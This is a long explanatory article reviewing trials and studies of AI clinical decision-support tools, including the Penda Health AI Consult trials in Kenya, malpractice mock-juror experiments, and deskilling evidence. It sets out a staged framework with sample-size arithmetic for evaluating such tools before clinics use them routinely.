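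However, radiologists can't know which disagreements will end in court. Rejecting a warning that proves right could lead to a lawsuit, while accepting a false one usually means only another scan. Bernstein told Axios that this imbalance could encourage defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment measured jurors' opinions, so it doesn't show whether radiologists act this way.

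An earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults had a similar result for treatment decisions. The legal researchers who ran it concluded that doctors who follow an AI's advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people assume, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

The order of work also affects blame. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* randomly assigned 282 mock jurors to one of two versions of a missed brain bleed. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 percent of jurors thought the radiologist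 who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53 percent for the one who read it twice. Both radiologists missed the bleed, so jurors were rewarding visible effort. Still, the result gives hospitals a legal reason to let doctors form their own view first, if they have time for a second reading.

Neither set of mock verdicts can predict what a court would decide. Participants had far less detail than real jurors, who also hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate together. Experts told Axios that there are few legal precedents for how AI changes malpractice liability.

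The American Medical Association is trying to change the law before courts set those precedents. In November 2026 it called for federal and state legislation to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Performance data would help doctors decide when to check an AI's advice, and might help them in court. A liability shield could make it easier for doctors to disagree with an AI, but if it also covered those who accept bad advice unchecked, it would remove one of their reasons to check.

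## AI decision support in working clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has hosted some of the largest tests of an LLM with real patients. Doctors in laboratory experiments often accept wrong advice from an AI, but clinicians at Penda more often left good advice unused.

Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and a supervised internship, provide most of the care there. They treat almost every kind of complaint, often without a senior colleague to ask. Their software, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the electronic medical record. When an officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

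A green light means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the officer may click or ignore, and red opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or leave it. The light rates the clinician's work, whereas a similar traffic light in the Lahore experiment on warnings rated the AI's advice.

### A trial that counted treatment failures

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in *Nature Medicine*. Between April and July 2025, they randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised officers instead of patients because anything an officer learned from the tool with one patient would likely carry over to the next.

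Unlike the trials of crowd consultation, this trial measured patient outcomes. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two family physicians independently judged each reported event.

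Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officers had the LLM and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officers did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure with the LLM were 0.77 times the odds without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment therefore reversed the direction of the difference, but the difference was not statistically significant before or after adjustment.

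The two figures can differ in direction because the groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the LLM treated 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it treated 401. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a comparison.

| | Failures without the LLM | Failures with the LLM |
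|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The LLM does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjustment compares patients within the same clinic and then combines the results. It also accounts for some officers having more failures than others, so one busy officer with difficult patients cannot dominate a group's total.

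Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the most likely cause is the uneven spread of patients. The adjusted figure is the better guide to the tool's effect. It was also the main analysis, not one the researchers turned to after seeing disappointing raw rates. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the LLM, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

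### What the interval leaves open

The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A reduction of five per 1,000 would be worthwhile, because Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year and the same effect across all of them would prevent about 2,000 failures. The model's fees averaged 4 cents a patient, or about $8 for each failure prevented, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software.

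The trial was too small to confirm a benefit of that size. Its designers assumed the LLM would halve failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent, which was very optimistic for a tool that only makes suggestions. A rough calculation using their other assumptions suggests that a trial would need 40,000 to 50,000 patients to detect a reduction of about a quarter. The researchers estimate that it would need more than 100,000 to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths.

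The abstract concludes that the LLM "was safe but did not reduce treatment failure". The data don't fully support either claim. The trial did not show a reduction in treatment failure, but a useful one remains quite possible. In the LLM group, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial could have missed a substantial increase in serious harm. The paper's discussion acknowledges that the trial cannot establish equal safety.

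The trial may have understated any benefit from the AI tool. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, which leaves less for an AI to correct. Officers from the two groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss their cases, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool.

The timing may have mattered more, because an earlier Penda study of the same tool ended on 18 April 2025, four days before the trial began enrolling patients. If the researchers assigned the officers to new groups for the trial, roughly half of the comparison group had probably just used AI Consult for up to eleven weeks. Anything they had learned from it would have made the two groups more alike.

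### How officers answered 1,000 red alerts

A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts, which appeared when the model classified an officer's entry as wrong or dangerous. The panel rated 91.8 percent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel judged 71.6 percent of these decisions unjustified.

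That last figure alone doesn't show whether the problem was under-reliance or over-reliance, but the counts in the paper's diagram of the alerts nearly settle the question.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 |
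| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 |
| Decisions the panel judged unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 |

The diagram does not link the rating of each piece of advice to the verdict on the officer's decision, but minimum counts can be worked out from the totals. Officers partly followed 41 pieces of neutral or unsafe advice. Even if the panel judged all 41 of those decisions unjustified, at least 446 of the 487 unjustified partial responses were to safe advice. By the same reasoning, at least 188 of the 214 unjustified refusals were of safe advice.

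Under-reliance therefore accounts for between 634 (89 percent) and 693 of the 716 unjustified decisions. Over-reliance accounts for at most 56 (8 percent) if it includes following neutral advice, and at most 25 if it includes only following advice rated unsafe. The 15 unjustified decisions to follow advice fully were probably the same 15 in which officers fully followed neutral or unsafe advice, though the matching totals don't prove it.

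Over-reliance was rare mainly because the system seldom gave unsafe advice. Officers fully followed 20 percent of the safe advice and 21 percent of the unsafe advice, so full acceptance was almost unrelated to safety. They rejected unsafe advice outright more often than safe advice, in 17 of 42 cases (40 percent) compared with 22 percent. The percentages for unsafe advice are imprecise because there were only 42 cases, but they give little reason to think that the officers would have caught a worse model's errors.

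The panel may have been too harsh on some officers, because it worked from records that might not show that a drug was out of stock or that the patient could not pay for a test. Most of the decisions it judged unjustified were also partial responses, in which the officer had followed some of the advice. In the earlier Penda study, one clinician complained that prescribing an injection triggered a red alert even after they had recorded that the patient vomited everything taken by mouth. Repeated alerts like this could lead clinicians to dismiss later ones.

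Because the sample includes only red alerts, it also excludes over-reliance on green ticks, which give an officer who has made a mistake a reason to stop thinking about the case. In the earlier study, physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was green.

### When doing nothing looks like following advice

An evaluation of the previous version of AI Consult seems at first to contradict the findings above. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan doctors review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. The reviewers thought the model's response contained a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits. In 67 of these (58 percent), the recommendation appeared wholly or partly in the officer's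 final notes. By the paper's count, officers took up beneficial advice in only 22 percent of the cases where the model offered it.

Officers' habit of leaving their notes unchanged could explain much of the gap between 58 and 22 percent, which might otherwise suggest that they preferred harmful advice to good advice. They made no changes in response to the model in 62 percent of visits. When the researchers later audited the most serious "harmful" responses, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who changed nothing would therefore appear to have followed the advice when it was harmful in this way and to have rejected it when it was good.

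Endorsing a clinician's mistake can still do harm, because it may remove a doubt that would have led to a second look. This differs from the laboratory experiments, where planted errors led participants to abandon correct answers. The clinic study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the endorsed mistakes the officers would have corrected on their own. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

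Made-up content was less of a problem than the model's agreement with errors. Reviewers found made-up or clinically inaccurate content in 50 visits (3.4 percent). In some, the model misread local shorthand, for example taking "FGC", which an officer used for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. In others, it treated an oxygen saturation of 95 percent as abnormal, although that can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

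In a parallel study, clinicians at Penda said that responses that fit poorly had lowered their confidence in the tool. A few irrelevant suggestions may therefore have led officers to ignore some good advice later.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study that ended just before the trial, had reported a clear success. It compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Half of the officers in each clinic, chosen at random, had AI Consult. For the others, the software recorded its alerts without showing them.

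A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The approximate error rates below follow from the published error reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
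| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Patients in both groups reported almost the same results. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those whose officers had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others (p = 0.23). About 60 percent of patients had no outcome data, so this small difference is uncertain.

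The error rates help explain why a real improvement in care might barely change outcomes. Physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits conducted without the tool, yet only about one patient in 23 still felt unwell a week later, so most of the errors evidently did not prevent recovery. A child with a cold usually gets better with or without an unnecessary antibiotic, and a missing follow-up plan makes no difference to someone who recovers before needing it.

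Even if treatment errors had caused every treatment failure in the later trial, cutting those errors by 13 percent would have reduced failures by only about 13 percent, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 17 or 18. The trial could not reliably detect even a change several times that size, so the two studies are compatible. The tool could prevent more failures than this calculation suggests if the errors it catches are more dangerous than average, and its red alerts are meant to flag such errors.

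Part of the improvement may have come from fuller notes rather than better care. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The physicians could judge only what was in the notes. If an officer had always asked about allergies but began recording the answer only after an alert, the rated error would disappear without any change in the consultation. This probably explains some of the large reduction in history-taking errors, but it is a weaker explanation for the drop in wrong diagnoses.

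The later trial has the same difficulty. Its panel found that officers with the LLM were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). But the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the notes, so better notes may partly reflect GPT-4o's writing. The trial also looked at specific decisions and found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, malaria treatment, or care for high blood pressure and malnutrition, though some of these groups were small.

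Some outcome measures can make better care look worse. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of patients who had received inappropriate medication went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3 percent of those who had received only appropriate medication. Some patients presumably wanted an antibiotic and looked for another clinic when the officer rightly refused. A tool that reduced needless prescribing could therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere. Other benefits, such as better blood pressure control, would take years to appear, so they would not be detected after 8 or 14 days.

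Physicians rating the same visit often disagreed. Their agreement on whether there was an error was only 0.22 to 0.29 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's. Random disagreement usually blurs differences between groups, so it is unlikely to have created the improvement. OpenAI's involvement is a better reason for caution, because it funded the study, employed some of its authors and selected the physicians who rated the visits. The Gates Foundation funded the later trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for that trial but had no part in the analysis. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

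### Getting clinicians to act on an alert

Warnings alone did not change what officers did. At the start of the earlier study, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, although only one group could see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and told officers how their share of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. By the end of the study, the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert had fallen to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others.

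Treatment errors were 4 percent lower during the first month and 13 percent lower afterwards. Improvements to the software and growing familiarity with it could explain some of that change, but the coaching probably helped. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its result is closer to what an ordinary clinic would get after installing the software. It may underestimate what the software could do with active management.

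Paying more attention to the alerts may take more time. In the earlier study, officers spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a patient with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. If the advice is useful only when officers spend the extra minutes, a busy clinic may not have time to use the tool in the way that works best.

Two patients in the earlier study died after the software's advice went unseen or unheeded. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose officer was in the comparison group, where the software ran silently. It had flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose officer did have the tool. It recommended oxygen and a new assessment of the child's breathing, but red alerts were not reliably visible at that early stage,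 and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. Reviewers thought that following the advice might have prevented both deaths, though neither case proves that it would have.

### An American clinic where doctors may not have seen the advice

The main uncertainty in a study from Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic run by a Los Angeles hospital group, is whether clinicians saw the AI's advice. Patients first answer about 25 questions from an AI in a chat. The system combines their answers with their medical records and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals before they talk to a doctor by video. It uses specialised machine-learning models with added medical rules, so the results don't apply directly to LLMs.

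In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025), Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues examined 461 visits from the summer of 2024. The AI and the doctor fully agreed in 57 percent of them. Experienced physicians then scored all the disagreements and a sample of the agreements.

| | AI's recommendations | Doctor's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
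| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Scored higher than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

The AI's lead over doctors was largest for urinary symptoms, where the AI scored higher in 41 percent of visits and the doctor scored higher in 9 percent. According to Zeltzer and colleagues, the AI was better at following guidelines and spotting warning signs, while doctors were better at adapting when the patient said something new on the video call.

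Doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and the software did not record whether they did. If they read the advice and rejected it, the visits in which the AI scored higher are evidence of under-reliance like that at Penda. If they never scrolled down, the study only compares two independent opinions, and we can't learn from it how doctors respond to advice. In that case, moving the suggestions to the top of the screen might help more than improving the model.

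K Health, which makes the system, funded the study, and its employees scored the visits knowing which recommendations came from the AI. This arrangement could easily favour the product, even if everyone tried to be fair. The comparison also covered only five groups of symptoms on which the AI had already done well, and left out 133 visits in which the system had withheld its recommendations because it was unsure. The 10-point lead in optimal recommendations is therefore an estimate for the kinds of visits the AI handles best. The study did not follow patients to see whether the difference affected them.

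### A Swiss trial in which doctors did get the list

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swiss emergency department trial of Isabel Pro, an older program that lists possible diagnoses for a patient's symptoms. Four hospitals alternated between working with and without the program from June 2022 to June 2023, and doctors could not easily overlook its advice when they used it. The trial, known as DDx-BRO, included 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague complaints such as weakness.

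Study nurses entered each patient's basic details in advance, urged the doctor to consult the program straight after the examination, and reminded the doctor at least twice if necessary. The main measure was whether a patient had any warning sign of a poor diagnosis within 14 days, which meant needing unscheduled care, a changed diagnosis, an unexpected move to intensive care, or death.

This happened to 18 percent of patients in each group, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.96 (interval 0.71 to 1.3). The trial is fairly strong evidence against a large benefit. At this baseline, the interval ranges from about 4 or 5 fewer affected patients per 100 to about 4 more.

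An earlier review, published in 2016, put Isabel's accuracy at 89 percent, the highest of the programs it covered. But the resident doctors in the trial discussed every patient with a senior colleague before the patient left the department, so they got a second opinion even when they had not used Isabel.

The outcome also only partly reflected the quality of diagnosis. When senior physicians reviewed the records of 50 patients with the warning sign, they found a missed chance to make the diagnosis in 54 percent, compared with 4 percent of 50 patients without it. The sign was linked to worse diagnosis, but nearly half of the patients who had it might have fared the same with a perfect diagnosis. A tool that prevented a fifth of the missed chances would lower the overall rate of the outcome only from 18 percent to about 16, far less than the five-point drop the trial was designed to detect.

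Two older randomised trials of general decision support, which Hautz and colleagues cite, also found no improvement. One tested software that suggested laboratory tests, in a study of 10,663 patients of Belgian general practitioners. The other compared 936 patients whose care used a decision-support program with 966 who had usual care. The results show that a tool can score well on written cases and still bring no improvement in a working department. They don't show that new tools will fail, because current LLMs are far more capable than any of these programs.

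### Whether clinicians lose skill

An AI that helps clinicians today could still leave them less able to work without it. The paper on the Kenyan trial raises this possibility and cites a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that had introduced software at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, doctors used the AI in some examinations but not in others, depending on the date.

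The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. This drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large enough to matter to patients. All 19 doctors were experienced.

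A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. The patients may also have differed, and there was no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI.

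Doctors also found adenomas less often in examinations with AI (25.3 percent) than they had before AI was introduced (28.4 percent). Such software usually raises detection in randomised trials, so part of the decline probably came from a change in patients or workload. Doctors may also have become so much less attentive that the software could not make up the difference.

If the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They may have got used to the software drawing their eyes to the right place and searched less carefully on days without it. Three months is a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to forget how to recognise a growth. Attention might recover quickly if the AI were removed for good, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

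The evidence from Penda suggests the opposite. The share of visits in which an officer's first entry triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers with the tool, but stayed between 45 and 50 percent among those without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers were learning to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them, and several officers described the software as a learning tool.

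That is a reasonable reading, but officers may partly have learned how to avoid alerts. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red alert, so an officer could avoid many alerts by recording temperature and blood pressure every time. This is a good habit, but it is a different skill from recognising an unusual disease. The study also did not remove the tool to test whether officers kept their new habits.

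The timing of the software's input may explain some of the contrast between Poland and Kenya. The colonoscopy software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking for it, so the doctor can rely on it for part of the search. AI Consult comments only after the officer has written something down, so the officer makes the first attempt and can learn from any correction.

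## How to evaluate these tools before routine use

Before adopting one of these tools, a clinic needs to know whether the tool works with the clinic's own patients and staff. Tests on stored cases should come first because they are the cheapest and can't hurt anyone. Tests during patient care cost more and carry some risk, so they are worth running only if the tool has passed the earlier ones.

| Stage | Question it answers | Result that should stop the process |
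|---|---|---|
| Stored local cases | Does the tool find diagnoses that local clinicians miss? | It adds few correct diagnoses, or misses dangerous diseases that clinicians catch |
| Silent running beside normal care | Does it still work on live, unfinished notes? | Accuracy drops sharply, advice comes too late, or most alerts are false |
| Small supervised trial | What do clinicians do with the advice? | It spoils as many diagnoses as it corrects, or contributes to serious harm |
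| Randomised trial | Do patients do better? | Harm passes a preset limit, or the result rules out a worthwhile benefit |
| Monitoring | Does each new version still work here? | The new version fails a test that the old one passed |

The clinic should turn each entry in the last column into a number before it sees any results. Otherwise, the people who chose the tool will be tempted to decide that a poor score is good enough.

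The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering a similar sequence. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers tools built on LLMs. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the methods the FDA paper suggests for testing these tools in care: past patients' data, silent running, actors playing patients, clinicians' review of cases, and prospective studies. The FDA would test the finished product as clinics will use it, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A high score for GPT-4o alone would therefore not count as a score for a tool built on it.

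### Stored cases

A clinic can start by testing the tool on a few hundred consecutive patients whose diagnosis later became clear. If staff choose the cases, they will tend to choose memorable ones and leave out the many patients who had nothing seriously wrong. The notes given to the tool must end before anyone knew the diagnosis, because otherwise they may contain the answer. With 400 patients, a measured accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

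The most useful result is how often the tool found diagnoses the clinicians missed. If they missed 80 of the 400 cases and the tool found only 8 of those, even perfect use of its advice would raise accuracy by just 2 percentage points, and the clinic could end the evaluation there.

There is often no single right next step for a patient, so the clinic must choose whom to compare the tool with. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy for device makers, reports two options, the consensus of a panel of clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". A tool can beat the median clinician and still fall well short of the panel. For a clinic deciding whether to add the tool to its current care, its own clinicians are the more relevant comparison, although comparing the tool with a panel would show how much room for improvement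 remains.

LLMs need some tests that older software didn't. An LLM can give different answers to the same case on different days or when the case is reworded, so the clinic should run each case several times and vary the wording. It should also count needless referrals to the emergency department. A tool could avoid missing any heart attacks by sending every patient there, but the FDA paper treats such over-caution as a harm.

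Marking all these answers by hand is expensive. Innolitics notes that the paper allows for another LLM to mark them, provided that LLM is independent of the tool's maker. This could make a test with thousands of cases affordable. But because models tend to make the same mistakes, human markers should check a random sample of the answers the LLM accepted as well as those it rejected.

Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published STARD-AI, the current guideline for reporting this kind of study, in September 2025 (*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It adapts an older standard for studies of diagnostic tests. Researchers who follow its checklist state the tool's intended use and how it fits into the clinic's work. Stating the intended use is particularly useful for ranked lists, since that use determines which top-k figure matters.

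STARD-AI, like the other guidelines below, lists what researchers should report. A study can follow every item and still show that the tool is useless, so a vendor's claim to have followed the guideline is not evidence that the tool works.

### Silent running

Retrospective tests use stored notes, which are tidier than live ones. In 2025 the FDA acknowledged that such tests and fixed benchmarks do not effectively predict how a device will behave in changing, real-world conditions, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. During silent running, the tool receives each patient's notes as the clinician writes them and stores its advice without showing it to anyone.

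Silent running can reveal problems that tests on stored cases can miss. A field that is always complete in the final record may be empty when the tool needs it, or the advice may appear after the patient has left. Silent running also shows how many alerts clinicians would receive. If the tool raises 40 alerts a day and reviewers agree with only 4, clinicians will probably soon stop reading them.

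STARD-AI still suits this stage because the study measures accuracy. The clinic has to decide in advance what to do when the hidden advice looks urgent. One patient at Penda died after silent software had flagged the need for a closer examination. A senior clinician could review the most serious alerts within minutes and step in where necessary, although some of the software's advice could then affect care during the test.

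### A small supervised trial

Clinicians can first practise using the tool with actors playing patients. Any test of how they respond to deliberately wrong advice belongs at this stage, because no real patient can be hurt. The clinic can then try the tool with perhaps 300 real patients, while a senior clinician checks every diagnosis that clinicians change after using it, before treatment where time allows.

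The relevant guideline for early studies of AI decision support in live care is DECIDE-AI, published in 2022. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should report who used the tool and how often, whether users agreed with its advice, what went wrong, and any changes to the software during the study. These details help a clinic tell whether the advice was bad or clinicians didn't read it. If clinicians rarely opened the tool, changing the display or coaching the staff may be better than abandoning it.

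A trial of 300 patients can reveal that a tool is dangerous, but it is too small to establish safety. Even if the advice seriously harms none of them, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 100, which would be far too high for a tool that thousands of patients will encounter.

### Counting switches in both directions

To measure reliance, the software should record and lock the clinician's initial diagnosis before showing the advice, then record the final diagnosis. It should also record whether the clinician opened the advice. Researchers can then compare both diagnoses and the advice with the reference standard. They can count how many diagnoses changed from wrong to correct after the advice and how many changed from correct to wrong, which are the two parts of the net-effect formula.

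In the following invented trial, junior doctors see 600 patients and senior doctors see 400. Each group starts with 360 correct diagnoses.

| | Junior doctors | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, advice right | 120 | 20 |
| Switched to the right answer | 78 (65%) | 10 (50%) |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 22 (55%) | 12 (30%) |
| Net change in correct diagnoses | +56 | −2 |

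Overall accuracy rises from 72.0 to 77.4 percent with the tool, but the senior doctors become slightly less accurate. Reporting only the total would hide this and suggest that everyone should use the tool. The senior doctors are better at telling good advice from bad, but they made so few mistakes alone that the advice had little to correct. The clinic might give the tool only to junior doctors, though it would need more data before relying on a difference of two diagnoses.

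The clinic should also make this table separately for each age group, sex, ethnic group and language. A tool may give worse advice about types of patients who were rare in its training data, or doctors may accept its mistakes more readily for some patients than for others. This trial has only 34 switches to a wrong answer, too few to calculate reliable percentages for several groups, but researchers can still read all 34 cases and judge how much harm each switch could have caused.

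Doctors may correct some wrong answers just by taking a second look. To measure this effect, the software can withhold the advice in a random share of cases and only ask the doctor to reconsider. If doctors correct 5 percent of their wrong answers in those cases and 30 percent when they see the advice, the advice probably accounts for about 25 percentage points of the improvement. Evaluators need to make the same comparison for right answers that become wrong.

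### The cost of asking first

Writing down a first answer took an extra minute and a half per case in Everett and colleagues' trial, which would add almost 40 minutes to a day with 25 patients. The extra time might be shorter in real consultations, because clinicians already write notes, but even half of it would matter to most clinics.

Asking doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the tool's advice may change the behaviour that researchers are trying to measure. Some doctors, once committed to a diagnosis, may think harder about the case or defend their answer against good advice. Others may write the first thing that comes to mind because they know help is coming. Their first answers would then be worse than their normal work, and the tool would appear to correct mistakes they would not have made without it.

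A clinic can measure this effect by requiring doctors to answer first in only a random fifth of cases. If final accuracy is 82 percent in those cases and 76 percent in the rest, answering first has improved the doctors' decisions, and the switch counts come from a safer way of working than the clinic's normal routine. The clinic could then require a first answer in every case or accept lower accuracy without it. If the two figures are close, the counts are a better guide to ordinary use, although the kinds of mistakes could still differ.

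An easier option is to use the notes clinicians already write. If the tool responds only after they have entered a diagnosis, as Penda's does, the original entry can serve as their first answer. This works only if the software keeps that entry when the clinician changes it.

### How large a randomised trial must be

A trial with patient outcomes needs far more people than the earlier stages because bad outcomes are uncommon. Suppose 2.0 percent of patients have a treatment failure and the tool might lower this to 1.5 percent. For the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of this size, the number of patients in each group is:

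n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985] / (0.020 − 0.015)²

The result is about 10,800 patients per group. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a small effect takes many patients. A trial designed to detect a fall from 2.0 to 1.0 percent, as the Kenyan trial was, would need only about 2,300 per group.

This calculation treats every patient as independent. In practice, a trial should usually randomise clinicians or clinics, as the Kenyan trial did. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per clinician. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results of one clinician's patients are. With an assumed ICC of 0.01:

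| Patients per clinician | Patients per group | Clinicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16,000 | 320 |
| 100 | 21,500 | 215 |
| 500 | 65,000 | 130 |

Recruiting more patients can't fully make up for having too few clinicians. With this ICC, the trial needs more than 100 clinicians per group even if each sees an unlimited number of patients. The Kenyan trial had 103 clinicians in total, so on these assumptions it would have been too small however long it ran.

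A single clinic can't run such a trial, but health systems can run one together. A clinic can then repeat the earlier stages to check that the tool works with its own patients. Researchers could also choose a more common outcome, such as any return visit, so that the trial needs fewer patients. But many return visits have nothing to do with the diagnosis, so the tool would probably affect them less.

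An independent committee should review the results during the trial and stop it if harm exceeds a limit set beforehand. If the final confidence interval includes a worthwhile benefit to patients, whether the tool provides one remains an open question. If the interval excludes such a benefit, a clinic has little reason to adopt the tool for its patients' sake, though the tool may still save time.

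*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is now the general guideline for reporting randomised trials. Its extension for AI, CONSORT-AI, dates from 2020 and is based on the previous version, so researchers should use the 2025 checklist and add the AI items. For these items, researchers report the exact version of the tool, how staff entered the data, how the output affected decisions, and what errors the tool made. A trial that randomises clinicians also needs the extension for cluster trials, which ECRIN's *CONSORT 2025 statement* lists.

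### When a new model replaces the old one

Recruiting 43,000 patients at the pace of the Kenyan trial would take about a year. In that time, the company that makes the model may release a better one or withdraw the one being tested.

Researchers could test the same version of the model throughout a trial. This shows clearly how that version performs, but clinics may have stopped using it by the time the results are available, and patients in the trial may miss out on a safer version. Keeping the version fixed also requires a contract with the model's maker. Innolitics advises companies to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes with their model suppliers now.

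For a long trial, it is usually better to test the whole service, including its updates. Before the trial starts, researchers would set out in the protocol what each new version must achieve on the stored cases and in silent running before it can replace the old one. They would also record which version was used for each patient. The comparison stays fair even if the model changes halfway through, as long as researchers recruit patients to both groups at the same time. The result is an average over several versions, and the trial will probably be too small to show which was best.

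A trial's result is still useful if a much stronger model appears after the trial ends. It shows whether advice reached clinicians in time and whether they acted on it, but the error rate and clinicians' reliance on the tool need measuring again. A clinic can reasonably adopt a new version before another large trial if that version passes the first three stages with better results. The case for adopting it is much weaker if the update also changes the display or lets the tool act without a clinician.

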